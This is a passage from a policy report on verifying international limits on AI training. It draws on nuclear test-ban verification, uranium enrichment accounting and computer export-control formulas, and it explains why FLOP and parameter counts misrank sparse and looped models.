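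R = 6.29 × Y^(1/3) × (t / Y^(1/3))^0.475

where R is the radius of the shock wave in metres and t is the time since the explosion in milliseconds. After one millisecond, the radius is 15.1 metres for a 150-kiloton explosion and 17.1 metres for a 300-kiloton one. Since doubling the yield moves the shock wave by only two metres, technicians have to survey the hole precisely. The Office of Technology Assessment estimated that an error of one metre changes the result by about 50 kilotons.

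Witnesses before Congress described CORRTEX as a "direct" measurement, in contrast to seismology. Lamb rejected the distinction because both methods involve inferring the yield from a signal that has passed through rock. The CORRTEX formula was fitted to data from American tests, most of them in Nevada. For one small explosion in loose, dry sediment, it gave about 60 per cent of the true yield.

The State Department claimed an uncertainty of a factor of 1.3 for CORRTEX above 50 kilotons. The Office of Technology Assessment thought seismology could match this once the Soviet site was calibrated. At Nevada, estimates from three kinds of seismic measurement had uncertainties of factors of 1.45, 1.74 and 2.13. Their random errors were independent, so a weighted average reduced the uncertainty to a factor of 1.33. Seismology did not require foreign technicians at every test.

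Reagan and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, agreed in December 1987 to try out the methods together. In this Joint Verification Experiment, each country exploded one bomb of 100 to 150 kilotons at its own site while scientists from the other measured the yield. The first explosion was in Nevada on 17 August 1988 and the second at Semipalatinsk on 14 September. According to a White House statement (Reagan Library, 1988), the United States aimed to persuade the Soviet Union to accept routine use of CORRTEX.

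The official results remained classified, but *Yields of Underground Nuclear Explosions at Azgir and Shagan River, USSR* (Sykes, 1991) cites a *New York Times* report that the American and Soviet teams had measured the Semipalatinsk explosion at 115 and 122 kilotons. *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations* (Sykes and Ekstrom, 1989) obtained 113 kilotons from distant seismic stations, using curves derived before the experiment. The experiment thus supported both the seismic method, which the administration had called inadequate, and the hydrodynamic method, which it wanted to promote.

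Sykes fitted a new line to explosions of announced yield in various parts of the world, corrected for differences between test sites, and used it to recalculate the yields of Soviet explosions up to mid-1988. He found five since 1976 with best estimates above the limit, between 157 and 170 kilotons. He judged all of them consistent with compliance, though he could not exclude violations of 10 per cent or less. He also had to divide the main Soviet testing area into three parts, because P-wave magnitudes for explosions of equal yield differed by about 0.15 between its north-east and south-west, enough to change an estimated yield by a factor of about one and a half.

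In 1990 the two governments replaced the treaty's verification protocol. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *TTBT Fact Sheet* (2017) lists its main provisions: seismic monitoring and on-site shock-wave measurement for tests planned above 50 kilotons, inspections for those above 35, and an exchange of geological data. The protocol's text, available from the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library, treats explosions within a tenth of a second of each other and inside a circle two kilometres across as one test and adds their yields, so neither side could split a large explosion into several smaller ones. Both countries ratified the treaty that year, but the Soviet Union had already carried out its last test, and American inspectors never used the new rules at Semipalatinsk.

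### From centrifuges to months

A centrifuge spins uranium gas so fast that the lighter uranium-235 atoms collect nearer the middle. Natural uranium contains 0.71 per cent uranium-235, fuel for most power reactors contains 3 to 5 per cent, and a bomb usually needs about 90 per cent. Centrifuges differ in length, speed and materials, so a count of machines does not show how quickly a country could make bomb material. Engineers compare centrifuges in separative work units (SWU), which measure how much separation a machine performs, whatever its design.

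The calculation assigns a value to each kilogram of uranium according to x, the fraction that is uranium-235:

V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x / (1 − x))

Separative work is the value of the uranium that leaves the plant minus the value of the uranium that enters:

SWU = P × V(product) + W × V(waste) − F × V(feed)

P, W and F are the masses in kilograms. A centrifuge splits the gas into two streams whose concentrations differ by an amount proportional to x(1 − x). Physicists chose the value function V so that this factor cancels out. A given machine therefore performs nearly the same separative work in a year whether it enriches natural uranium or reactor fuel.

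Suppose a plant makes one kilogram of 90 per cent uranium from natural uranium and leaves 0.3 per cent uranium-235 in the waste. Since none is lost, the plant needs (0.9 − 0.003) / (0.00711 − 0.003), or 218.2 kilograms of feed, and produces 217.2 kilograms of waste. The values per kilogram are 1.758 for the product, 5.771 for the waste and 4.869 for the feed. The work is about 1.8 + 1,253.8 − 1,062.6, or 193 SWU. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) takes 25 kilograms of uranium-235 as the amount from which a state might make a bomb. Producing that amount as 90 per cent uranium means making 27.8 kilograms, which requires about 5,360 SWU.

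The 2015 agreement allowed Iran to enrich uranium with 5,060 of its oldest centrifuges, the IR-1, for ten years. Each IR-1 performs about 0.9 separative work units (SWU) a year, although estimates vary. Iran also had to put about a thousand newer IR-2m machines, each able to do the work of about five IR-1s, into monitored storage. For fifteen years, it could keep no more than 300 kilograms of uranium gas enriched to 3.67 per cent, which contains about 203 kilograms of uranium.

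The next table shows what each limit contributed, assuming that an IR-2m produces 4.5 SWU a year and that Iran would use up its enriched stock before turning to natural uranium.

| Situation | Work needed (SWU) | Capacity (SWU per year) | Time to 27.8 kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,060 IR-1s, no enriched stock | 5,360 | 4,550 | 14 months |
| 5,060 IR-1s, stock at the limit | 4,420 | 4,550 | 12 months |
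| 5,060 IR-1s, 840 kg or more of 3.67% uranium | 1,460 | 4,550 | 4 months |
| Stock at the limit, plus 1,000 IR-2ms | 4,420 | 9,050 | 6 months |

Most of the work of making bomb material goes into the first few per cent of enrichment, and Iran held several tonnes of enriched uranium before the agreement. Limiting its centrifuges but not its stocks would therefore have left it about four months from bomb material. Limiting the number of centrifuges regardless of model would have allowed Iran to replace its IR-1s with better ones. The negotiators used separative work to choose the limits, but the inspectors mainly had to count centrifuges of each model and weigh and sample uranium.

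The estimate leaves out the time needed to rearrange the centrifuges and to build a weapon. It also covers only equipment that inspectors know about, so the agreement needed separate measures to detect a secret plant. The United States withdrew in 2018, and Iran began to exceed the limits the following year.

### Physical law, calibration and a fixed target

Both conversions rested on physics, on calibration against known cases, and on a target that stayed the same. The strength of seismic waves depends on the energy of the explosion and the rock they pass through. Analysts checked the constants against explosions of known yield, and checked the output of Iran's centrifuges against the uranium IAEA inspectors had measured going in and coming out. A kiloton meant the same in 1990 as in 1974. The 25 kilograms of uranium-235 is a convention, since a skilled designer could build a weapon with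 less, but the parties did not have to redefine it each year.

For AI, physics helps with only the first of the conversion's two steps. The number of chips, their speed and the running time set an upper limit on the FLOP a developer could have used. The second step, from FLOP to capability, relies on scaling laws fitted to past models. The equations relating seismic magnitude to yield were fitted curves too, but geophysics explained why they differed between sites, and surface waves gave an independent estimate of the correction. Inspectors have no comparable theory for working out how much to correct a FLOP count when a developer adopts a new architecture.

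Calibration is more promising. Two states could each train an agreed model while the other observed, and then test both models in the same way, much as the United States and the Soviet Union measured each other's bombs in 1988. But training methods change constantly, and each major change would require a new calibration, as a new test site would. Sykes could use the same calibration for Semipalatinsk tests from the 1960s and the 1980s because the rock there does not change. A state could also adopt a better training method just after a calibration. The test ban dealt with the equivalent problem by confining weapon tests to declared sites. MIRI's proposal to restrict training to a list of approved algorithms would serve the same purpose, but it would hinder research much more.

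The third condition fails if the target is capability. Researchers have no unit for capability that corresponds to a kiloton. A bomb's yield is fixed once it has exploded, but a model can improve after inspectors have assessed it. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, gives the example of reasoning models, which can gain new abilities by computing for longer, without another training run. Drafters could limit computation instead, since 10^24 FLOP will be the same quantity in ten years, but the capability that much computation allows would keep rising. Daley accepts this and treats a compute limit as a source of early warning. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, look for ways to turn broad goals for AI governance into specific claims that another country can check, and acknowledge that the available methods vary in maturity.

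### How much doubt to accept

Even a well-calibrated conversion leaves some uncertainty, and governments must decide whether to accept it. Lamb points out that earlier American administrations considered distant seismic measurements good enough to monitor the 150-kiloton limit. The Reagan administration did not, although seismology had improved in the meantime. The Office of Technology Assessment argued that whether a treaty is verifiable always depends on a value judgement about how much a country expects to gain from the treaty, how likely the other side is to cheat, and how much harm a hidden violation would do.

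The 1963 negotiations over a complete test ban are a clearer example. Seismologists could not always distinguish a small underground test from an earthquake, so the two sides discussed how many suspicious events inspectors could visit each year. The Soviet Union offered three inspections and the United States asked for seven. Daley observes that neither number came from a technical expert. Each reflected how much doubt a government would accept, and the Soviet number also reflected how much spying the government would tolerate.

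The negotiators could have calculated what each number of inspections would achieve. Suppose seismologists cannot identify 70 events in a year, five of these are secret tests, and inspectors choose where to go at random and always recognise a test site. With three inspections, they have a 20 per cent chance of finding at least one test. With seven, they have a 42 per cent chance. A government that thinks a 20 per cent risk of exposure would deter its rival can accept three inspections, while one that wants near-certainty would reject even seven. The two sides never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that August banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but allowed them underground.

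Technical disputes also gave opponents of a ban a way to demand more. A country can muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. By Sykes's figures, a one-kiloton explosion packed tightly in salt has a magnitude of 4.46, but a sufficiently large cavity reduces this to 2.61, which the standard equation would convert to less than five tons of explosive. The method is impractical for large explosions, and the Office of Technology Assessment found no credible way to hide a test above 10 kilotons from a good monitoring network. Muffling therefore mattered little for a 150-kiloton limit but a great deal for a complete ban. Daley says opponents of a complete ban assumed that such cavities would be easy to build and hide, while supporters stressed the practical difficulties and the risk of getting caught.

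Daley expects the same arguments about AI. Negotiators would have to decide how large a secret training run inspectors must be able to detect, how reliably and how soon. They would also have to agree on when better algorithms had made the limit obsolete. Daley suggests that governments, AI laboratories and chip makers run joint trials before they take fixed positions, to learn what each monitoring method can detect and what information it reveals. His model is the Group of Scientific Experts, an international body that spent two decades testing methods later used to monitor the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. He thinks trials for AI would need to run in much shorter cycles.

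## What happened when export controls rated different computers with one number?

Since 1991, governments have used formulas to decide which computers and chips companies may export freely. The United States and its allies wanted to keep powerful computers from countries that might use them to design nuclear weapons, submarines or aircraft. Because computer designs varied so much, officials needed a rating that applied to all of them. They have used three formulas, and each left out something that later mattered.

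### Theoretical operations per second

Officials used the first formula, Composite Theoretical Performance, from August 1991 to April 2006. It gave a computer's speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). "Theoretical" meant the highest speed the design allowed, whatever the machine achieved on a real program. For each processor, the exporter multiplied the number of operations per second by a factor for the length of the numbers involved:

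length factor = 1/3 + (bits per number) / 96

An operation on 64-bit numbers counted as one and an operation on 32-bit numbers as two-thirds. The exporter then combined the results for all the processors in the machine.

The president set limits in MTOPS, and exports above them needed a licence. The limit for civilian buyers in countries such as China, Russia and India rose from 7,000 MTOPS in January 1996 to 28,000 by August 2000. *Export Controls* (2000), a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, explains how the administration chose the second number. Manufacturers expected to sell large numbers of eight-processor computers rated at 26,000 MTOPS by early 2001. Officials thought such common machines would be impossible to control, so they set the limit slightly above that rating.

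The limit thus followed the market rather than a judgement about which computers were dangerous. A study for the Defense and Commerce Departments had identified 172 military applications that ran on computers of up to 28,000 MTOPS, 47 of them on computers between 20,000 and 28,000. The president's report to Congress mentioned 22 and did not assess how their spread would affect national security. The study also warned that MTOPS was a rough guide, because a program that ran on one computer might not run on another with a higher rating.

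The government raised the limit again, to 85,000 MTOPS in January 2001 and to 190,000 a year later. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) puts most new desktop computers of 2004 at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS. Many of them would have needed a licence under the 1996 limit.

### Clusters of uncontrolled machines

The limits applied to individual computers, but a buyer could link many smaller ones into a cluster that worked on a single problem. Linking the machines added only 10 to 30 per cent to their cost. By 1999 engineers had built clusters of about 70,000 MTOPS from ordinary components, two and a half times the 28,000 limit that the president set the following year. GAO printed photographs of two clusters, one at Clemson University in South Carolina and one at a research centre in India, a country subject to that limit.

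Clusters did not replace every large computer. Analysts at Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, estimated that clusters performed at most about a third as well as the best purpose-built parallel machines. Some problems cannot be divided into parts that run at the same time. Staff at Los Alamos, another weapons laboratory, said clusters were harder to operate than to build. Adding up the ratings of the linked machines also overstates their combined performance, because it ignores the time they spend distributing work and exchanging results. But Livermore's analysts warned that ignoring clusters created "a false sense of security".

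Government and industry experts told GAO that MTOPS was an "outdated and invalid" basis for licensing. One complaint was that the rating depended mainly on a processor's clock speed and left out the time the processor spent fetching data from memory. A 1997 meeting of experts had already found that actual performance could differ from the rating by a factor of two. A better formula could have corrected this, but no formula for individual machines could resolve the other complaint, which was about clusters.

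The Commerce Department's technical advisers considered three replacements.

- Counting processors would have been simpler, but experts could not agree on what a processor was, and a count was no more accurate than MTOPS.
- Measuring power consumption relative to the size of the box failed because two equally fast computers could come in different boxes.
- Running a standard test program, such as Linpack, which solves a large set of linear equations, would have measured actual performance. But the result depended on the operating system, which the exporter might not know, and industry representatives warned that designers could get around any particular test.

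Other experts suggested requiring licences only for computers fast enough to make the published list of the world's 500 most powerful. Such a limit would have moved with technology without ever needing revision. That suits a country trying to keep its lead over others, but it would not work for a treaty meant to stop AI systems from passing a fixed level, because the permitted level would rise whenever the leaders advanced.

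### Adjusted Peak Performance

In 2005 the United States and Japan proposed a new formula to replace MTOPS in the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of exporting countries that coordinate controls on arms and on technology with military uses. The members accepted it unanimously, and American officials began to use it in April 2006. *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006), from the Commerce Department's export control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, gives two reasons for the change. MTOPS no longer ranked computers correctly, because it overrated machines built from ordinary processors relative to specialised supercomputers. It had also become hard to calculate. Exporters sometimes needed confidential design details, and even then experts disagreed about the result.

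The new formula counts only additions and multiplications of numbers with at least 64 bits:

APP = W1 × R1 + W2 × R2 + … + Wn × Rn

R is a processor's peak speed in trillions of operations per second, and W is its weight, which is 0.9 for a vector processor and 0.3 for any other. A vector processor applies one instruction to a whole list of numbers. The guide justifies the 0.9 by the share of peak speed that vector machines reached on the relevant programs. The result is in "weighted teraflops" (WT), and the first limit under this formula was 0.75 WT.

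The table shows three of the computers that the guide rates as examples. The cluster is assumed to have 1,024 nodes, each a separate computer with four AMD Opteron processors.

| Computer | Processors | Peak speed (trillion operations per second) | Rating (WT) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opteron cluster on an Ethernet network | 4,096 | 21.3 | 0.00624 |
| Cray XT3, Opterons on a proprietary network | 4,096 | 21.3 | 6.39 |
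| Cray X1E, vector processors on a proprietary network | 1,024 | 18.4 | 16.6 |

The cluster and the Cray XT3 have the same number of equally fast processors, yet the XT3's rating is about a thousand times higher. Under the rules, exporters count processors together only if special hardware connects them. A cluster on a standard network gets the rating of its fastest node, 0.00624 WT, however many nodes it has. The negotiators, who had not found a way to measure clusters, had stopped trying to control them because anyone could buy the parts. They concentrated on machines that only a few companies could build.

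The exemption would have been a serious gap in a treaty on AI. The guide lists InfiniBand among the standard networks that do not require adding up the ratings of the computers they connect, and many AI developers now use InfiniBand to connect thousands of chips for training. Under the exemption, such a cluster would have the same rating as one of its nodes.

According to the guide, a rating system for export controls has to meet four requirements, each of which leaves something out.

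- It must be easy to complete. Exporters can usually calculate APP from published specifications without running tests, but the result does not reflect how quickly data moves between the processor and memory.
- It must be independent of software. The guide acknowledges that better software can double a program's speed, but a computer's rating stays the same.
- The government must be able to audit it. This favours public information over trade secrets, although the guide makes an exception for reconfigurable chips, whose speed may depend on how the manufacturer or user programs them.
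- It must produce a single number. A computer therefore has the same rating for a task it does well and a task it does badly.

The second requirement is the hardest to reconcile with a limit on AI capability, since a trained model is itself software.

### Total Processing Performance

APP is unsuitable for AI chips because a processor that cannot handle 64-bit numbers has a rating of zero. Developers mostly train and run models with much shorter numbers, often of 16 or 8 bits. In October 2022 the United States therefore began to control AI chips with a different calculation, which it later named Total Processing Performance:

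TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per number

A multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations. The exporter calculates the product for each length of number the chip can handle and takes the highest result. Some chips can work faster by skipping zeros, but the exporter must use the speed without this shortcut.

The H100 and the later H200 use the same processor. Introl's *BIS Reverses Course*, an article from a data-centre contractor, gives its speed as 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 989.5 × 16, or 15,832. The processor performs twice as many operations per second with 8-bit numbers, which gives the same TPP. The MTOPS length factor, by contrast, would have rated the chip two-thirds higher for 8-bit work than for 16-bit work. Multiplying by the number of bits treats the two lengths as equal, which fits how designers build most chips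 but does not measure which length is more useful for AI.

A limit on TPP alone would invite the same evasion as clusters. Suppose a licence were necessary only at 4,800 or above. A manufacturer could divide the H100 design into four smaller chips of 3,958 each and sell them without a licence. Since October 2023 the rules have therefore also used performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres. The H100's area is 814 square millimetres, so its density is 19.4, and each of the four smaller chips would have the same density. The main control covers any data-centre chip that meets either of these conditions:

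- a TPP of at least 4,800
- a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92

A second category covers weaker chips, with a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density from 1.6 up to 5.92, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density from 3.2 up to 5.92.

### Chips designed to fit the limits

The American chip designer Nvidia responded to each version of the rules with products for the Chinese market. The 2022 rule applied only to chips that scored at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) or more. Nvidia slowed the connections and left the processor's speed for AI arithmetic unchanged. The 2023 rule dropped the condition on connections, so Nvidia had to reduce the processing speed. The table uses Nvidia's published specifications.

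| Export version | Limit | Original chip | Export version's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A800 | connection speed of 600 GB/s | A100: 600 | 400 |
| H800 | connection speed of 600 GB/s | H100: 900 | 400 |
| RTX 4090 D (a graphics card) | TPP of 4,800 | RTX 4090: 5,285 | 4,707 |
| H20 | TPP of 2,400 | H100: 15,832 | 2,368 |
| H20 | density of 3.2 | H100: 19.4 | 2.9 |

Nvidia's H20 chip was just below two export limits, much as naval designers had built cruisers to exactly the 10,000-ton treaty limit. It kept fast memory, which the rules did not limit. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it now needed a licence to export the H20, or any chip with similar memory or connection speeds, to China. Three months later the government said it would grant the licences.

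In January 2026 the government relaxed the policy for stronger chips. Exporting them to China still requires a licence, but officials now review applications case by case instead of presuming they will refuse them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) applies the new policy to chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth (the rate at which a chip can read data from its memory) below 6,500 GB/s. Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026), a law firm's summary, adds that the chips must not be for a restricted user or purpose.

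The rule names Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. By AMD's specifications, the MI325X performs about 1,307 trillion 16-bit operations per second and reads 6,000 GB/s from memory. Its TPP is therefore about 20,900, half a per cent below the limit. Nvidia's newer B200 exceeds both limits, with a TPP of about 36,000 and a memory bandwidth of 8,000 GB/s. The government seems to have decided which chips to allow and then set the limits to fit. The permitted chips were not obsolete. According to IFP, an American think tank, 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented AI clusters in December 2025 mainly used chips from the same generation as the H100 and H200.

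The Bureau of Industry and Security says in a statement on the rule that an independent laboratory in the United States must test the product to verify its performance, so the government does not rely entirely on the manufacturer's figures. This is encouraging for a treaty because a chip's speed is a physical property that a laboratory can measure without access to anyone's AI model. But each party would have to trust the laboratory, and testing one chip does not show how many others a country has.

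### Adding up different chips

A limit on a country's total computing power needs a way to add up chips made by different companies. The usual unit is the H100-equivalent. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database from a research organisation that tracks AI development, calculates it from peak speed with 8-bit numbers:

H100-equivalents = number of chips × (chip's 8-bit speed / H100's 8-bit speed)

Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 by this measure, so a million TPUv7s count as 2.3 million H100s. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would start monitoring at 16 H100s, or about seven TPUv7s.

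Counting chips without weighting them by computing power would misrepresent growth. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom, which makes processors for Google, shipped about 800,000 in the third quarter of 2026, 65 per cent more than in the previous quarter. Their combined computing power grew faster, doubling to 2 million H100-equivalents, because more of them were newer types. The average chip was equivalent to about 2.1 H100s in the second quarter and 2.5 in the third.

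The number of chips is often more uncertain than the weight given to each chip. Epoch AI estimates sales from company accounts, prices and press reports, and most of its 90 per cent confidence intervals span a factor of about two. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world total at more than 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026. An inspector with access to data centres could count the chips directly, but would still need agreed weights.

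Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, apply such weights to how long chips are used as well as how many there are. They want AI companies to publish, perhaps every two weeks, how they divide their computing power between research, serving customers and other work, so that outsiders can check whether a company is slowing down as promised. A company would record the chip type and chip-hours for each job, then convert the hours into one unit, such as H100-equivalent hours. It would publish the conversion ratios along with the totals, and an outside auditor would verify the report.

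The ratios used to convert between chips can change the result considerably. If a company spends 600,000 H100-hours on research and 400,000 TPUv7-hours on serving customers, research takes up 60 per cent of its chip-hours. That share falls to 39 per cent if each TPUv7 counts as 2.3 H100s, and to 33 per cent if each counts as three. A company that had promised to limit research would therefore benefit from a high ratio for the chips that serve its customers. Publishing the ratios allows others to object, but the parties to a treaty would do better to fix them in advance, as START I fixed the number of warheads counted for each type of missile.

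### Memory and networks

Processing speed is a poor guide to how fast a chip can generate text. To produce each token, the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory. A model with 70 billion 8-bit parameters takes up 70 gigabytes. An H100 reads 3,350 GB/s, so when serving one user it can generate at most about 48 tokens a second, one for each pass through the model. Its processing speed alone would allow about 14,000, so the processor spends most of its time waiting for data.

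| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Tokens per second allowed by arithmetic | Tokens per second allowed by memory, one user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,832 | 3,350 | 14,100 | 48 |
| H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 | 14,100 | 69 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 4,000 | 2,100 | 57 |

The H20 has 15 per cent of the H100's TPP but can generate text for a single user about a fifth faster. When a chip serves many users at once, it can read each parameter once and use it for all of them, so processing speed matters more. Training also uses the processor more, and the H20 is much weaker at it. The H20's value relative to the H100 therefore depends on the task.

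Memory size matters too. Wing's *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win*, an article from an investment firm, reports that the H200 generates up to 1.9 times as much text as the H100 with a 70-billion-parameter model, although the two have the same TPP. The H200's memory bandwidth is only 1.4 times as high, so the rest of the gain probably comes from its larger memory, which lets it serve more users at once. The article also describes a 405-billion-parameter model that needs about 1,053 gigabytes of memory at 16 bits. It fits on eight H200s but not on eight H100s, which have 640 gigabytes in total.

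*Inference Performance Index* (Li, 2026) compares chips by their memory and the communication between them as well as by FLOP/s. *Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year* (Li, 2026) uses this index and finds that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold. An agreement that counted only H100-equivalents would have missed much of that growth. The omission matters more if running a model for longer makes it more capable.

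The January 2026 rule adds a limit on memory bandwidth, which captures some of the difference between chips, but how well it does so depends on the chip's design. The rule counts only the bandwidth of DRAM, the separate memory chips that Nvidia and Google use. *The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI* points out that companies such as Groq and Cerebras build memory directly into the processor. Groq's first chip reads about 80,000 GB/s from this internal memory, more than twelve times the rule's limit, but counts as zero because it has no DRAM. Each chip holds only 230 megabytes, so a developer needs hundreds of them to run a large model. The same article argues that operations are not always comparable either, because in some designs each operation does more work per unit of data.

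A count of H100-equivalents also has the clustering problem, because it is the same whether the chips share one building and a fast network or sit in a hundred unconnected offices. Training depends on the network, since thousands of chips repeatedly exchange results and slow connections leave them idle. The 2022 rule tried to exploit this dependence by limiting connection speed, but DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, still trained its V3 model on 2,048 of the slower-connected H800s after adapting its software to reduce the delays. V3 became the basis for DeepSeek-R1, one of the models that MIRI's proposed training ban would have covered.

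Inspectors could record these properties separately and avoid choosing a single weight. According to EMSNow's *A Mixed Bag of Chips*, American exporters who use the 2026 rule already have to certify a chip's TPP, memory bandwidth, connection bandwidth, memory capacity and peak power. A treaty could use different figures from this list to set one limit for training and another for running models. Negotiators would have more numbers to agree on, but a manufacturer could no longer escape both limits by slowing down one part of a chip.

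## Why do parameter and operation counts mislead across AI architectures?

Compute limits are based on the assumption that a model trained with more operations is generally more capable. That assumption worked tolerably while most language models shared a basic design in which every parameter helps to process every token. Many newer models use only a small part of their parameters for each token, and some experimental ones use the same parameters several times. One such model can have more parameters than another but use fewer operations, and neither count reliably ranks them by performance.

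### Where the factor of six comes from

The six in the usual formula for training compute covers two steps. In the forward pass, the model predicts each next token in a passage, and in the backward pass, the training program works out how to adjust each parameter. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research service, put the forward pass at about two operations per parameter for each token: the chip multiplies a number by the parameter and adds the product to a running total. The backward pass takes about twice as many, because the program has to work out how the error depends on the parameter and also how it depends on the numbers that came from the previous layer. Two plus four gives six. When a model uses only some of its parameters for a token, the formula counts only those:

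training FLOP ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

In a conventional, or dense, model, all parameters are active. The rule leaves out the operations that relate the tokens in a passage to each other, which increase with the length of the passage. This omission matters little for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, where the rule gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP and a detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10^25. The factor also changes if a developer holds some parameters fixed while training the rest, because each fixed parameter takes about four operations per token.

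Parameter count alone is a poor guide to training compute, even among dense models. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) list a model with 600 million parameters that was trained on 36 trillion tokens, which took 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP. Another model on the list has six times as many parameters but took only 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, because it was trained on far fewer tokens.

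### Three systems and one limit

Suppose three developers each train a model on 15 trillion tokens. The first model is dense and has 70 billion parameters. The second is sparse and has a trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active for each token. The third is looped. It stores 3 billion parameters and passes its data through all of them eight times, so it does as much arithmetic per token as a dense model with 24 billion parameters. The table compares the number of operations each developer performs with the number an official would calculate by putting stored parameters into the formula.

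| System | FLOP performed | Side of a 10^24 limit | FLOP estimated from stored parameters | Side of a 10^24 limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 6.3 × 10^24 | above | 6.3 × 10^24 | above |
| Sparse | 2.9 × 10^24 | above | 9.0 × 10^25 | above |
| Looped | 2.2 × 10^24 | above | 2.7 × 10^23 | below |

All three runs exceed a limit of 10^24 FLOP, but the looped model appears to comply if the official counts stored parameters. None of the three reaches the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, but the same method makes the sparse model appear to be nine times over. The Commission's formula uses total parameters, but the guidelines restrict it to certain dense models, and other developers are to count the operations in each pass.

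An inspector can avoid this mistake by calculating the total from the number of chips and their speed, utilisation and running time, which requires no knowledge of the model's design. Erben and colleagues compared the two methods for 23 models and found that the results differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. They suggest that developers report both results and that regulators use the geometric mean. The European Commission lets developers choose a method and accepts an error of 30 per cent, so the true value behind a declared total of 8 × 10^24 could be anywhere from 5.6 × 10^24 to 1.04 × 10^25. A treaty would have to specify which end of such a range to use.

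### Sparse models

A sparse model divides parts of its network into blocks called experts and selects a few of them for each token. *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) describes an earlier formula, by Abnar and colleagues, for how this affects the model's loss, its average error in predicting text:

loss = a / N^α + b / D^β + c / (1 − S)^λ + d / ((1 − S)^δ × N^γ) + e

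N is the total number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens and S is the fraction of experts that stay inactive. The other letters are constants that researchers fit to the results of training runs. The loss falls as N or D grows and rises as S grows, so a model of a given total size gets worse as more of its experts stay inactive. But inactive experts also reduce the computation needed for each token, and the developer can use the saved computation to train a larger model or to train on more text.

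*Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) fitted a formula of this form to new training runs and found that, at each of five compute budgets, the best model at a higher sparsity had more total parameters, fewer active ones and a lower loss. The formula predicted the loss of models larger than those used to fit it with an error below half a per cent. So if two developers each report 10^24 FLOP and one model is much sparser, the sparser model is probably better.

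Total parameter count would not be a better measure. *Towards Principled Design of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models under Memory and Inference Constraints* (2026) found that loss falls steadily as the total rises, but that at a given total, activating more experts per token lowers the loss and dividing the model into more experts raises it. A treaty could try to correct a FLOP count for sparsity. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) suggests that adding experts sometimes shifts the scaling curve without changing its slope. Where that holds, a fixed correction factor would be enough, but the parties would still have to agree on its value and know how each model is built.

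Memory is a cruder check. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) includes a draft treaty whose monitoring threshold of 16 H100s applies to memory as well as speed. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, but the trillion-parameter model's parameters take up 2,000 gigabytes at 16 bits each. A developer could not fit them in the chip memory of an unmonitored cluster, but could still move them in and out of ordinary computer memory, which is slower.

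### Looped models

An operation count tends to underrate sparse models and, at least for predicting text, to overrate looped ones. Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, measured what repeating a layer achieves compared with adding a new one. Their ordinary models had 20 layers. The looped ones used two layers once at the start and two at the end, and repeated a block in the middle two, four or eight times. They made the block shorter as the repeats increased, so that every model still performed 20 layers' worth of computation. After 116 training runs, they arrived at this formula:

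effective parameters = parameters used once + r^0.46 × repeated parameters

Here r is the number of passes through the block. An exponent of 1 would mean that repeating a layer is as good as adding a new one, and an exponent of 0 would mean that repeating it adds nothing. At 0.46, eight passes make each parameter in the block worth about 2.6 parameters in an ordinary model. One model with 410 million parameters and four passes predicted text as well as an ordinary model with 580 million, but took as much computation to train as one with a billion.

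By this formula, the hypothetical looped model is equivalent to a dense model with 7.8 billion parameters. Training that dense model on the same text would take 7.0 × 10^23 FLOP, which is below the limit and about a third of what the looped model used. The exponent also depends on how the developer builds and trains the loop.

| Design of the loop | Exponent | Equivalent dense model | FLOP to train the dense model |
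|---|---|---|---|
| Basic version | 0.46 | 7.8 billion parameters | 7.0 × 10^23 |
| No backward pass for the earlier half of the loops | 0.38 | 6.6 billion | 6.0 × 10^23 |
| Extra parallel connections between loops | 0.65 | 11.6 billion | 1.04 × 10^24 |

Better connections between the loops would therefore move the model's dense equivalent across the limit. These figures are only illustrative. The hypothetical run uses about 5,000 times as much compute as the largest run in the experiments, which used around 4 × 10^20 FLOP.

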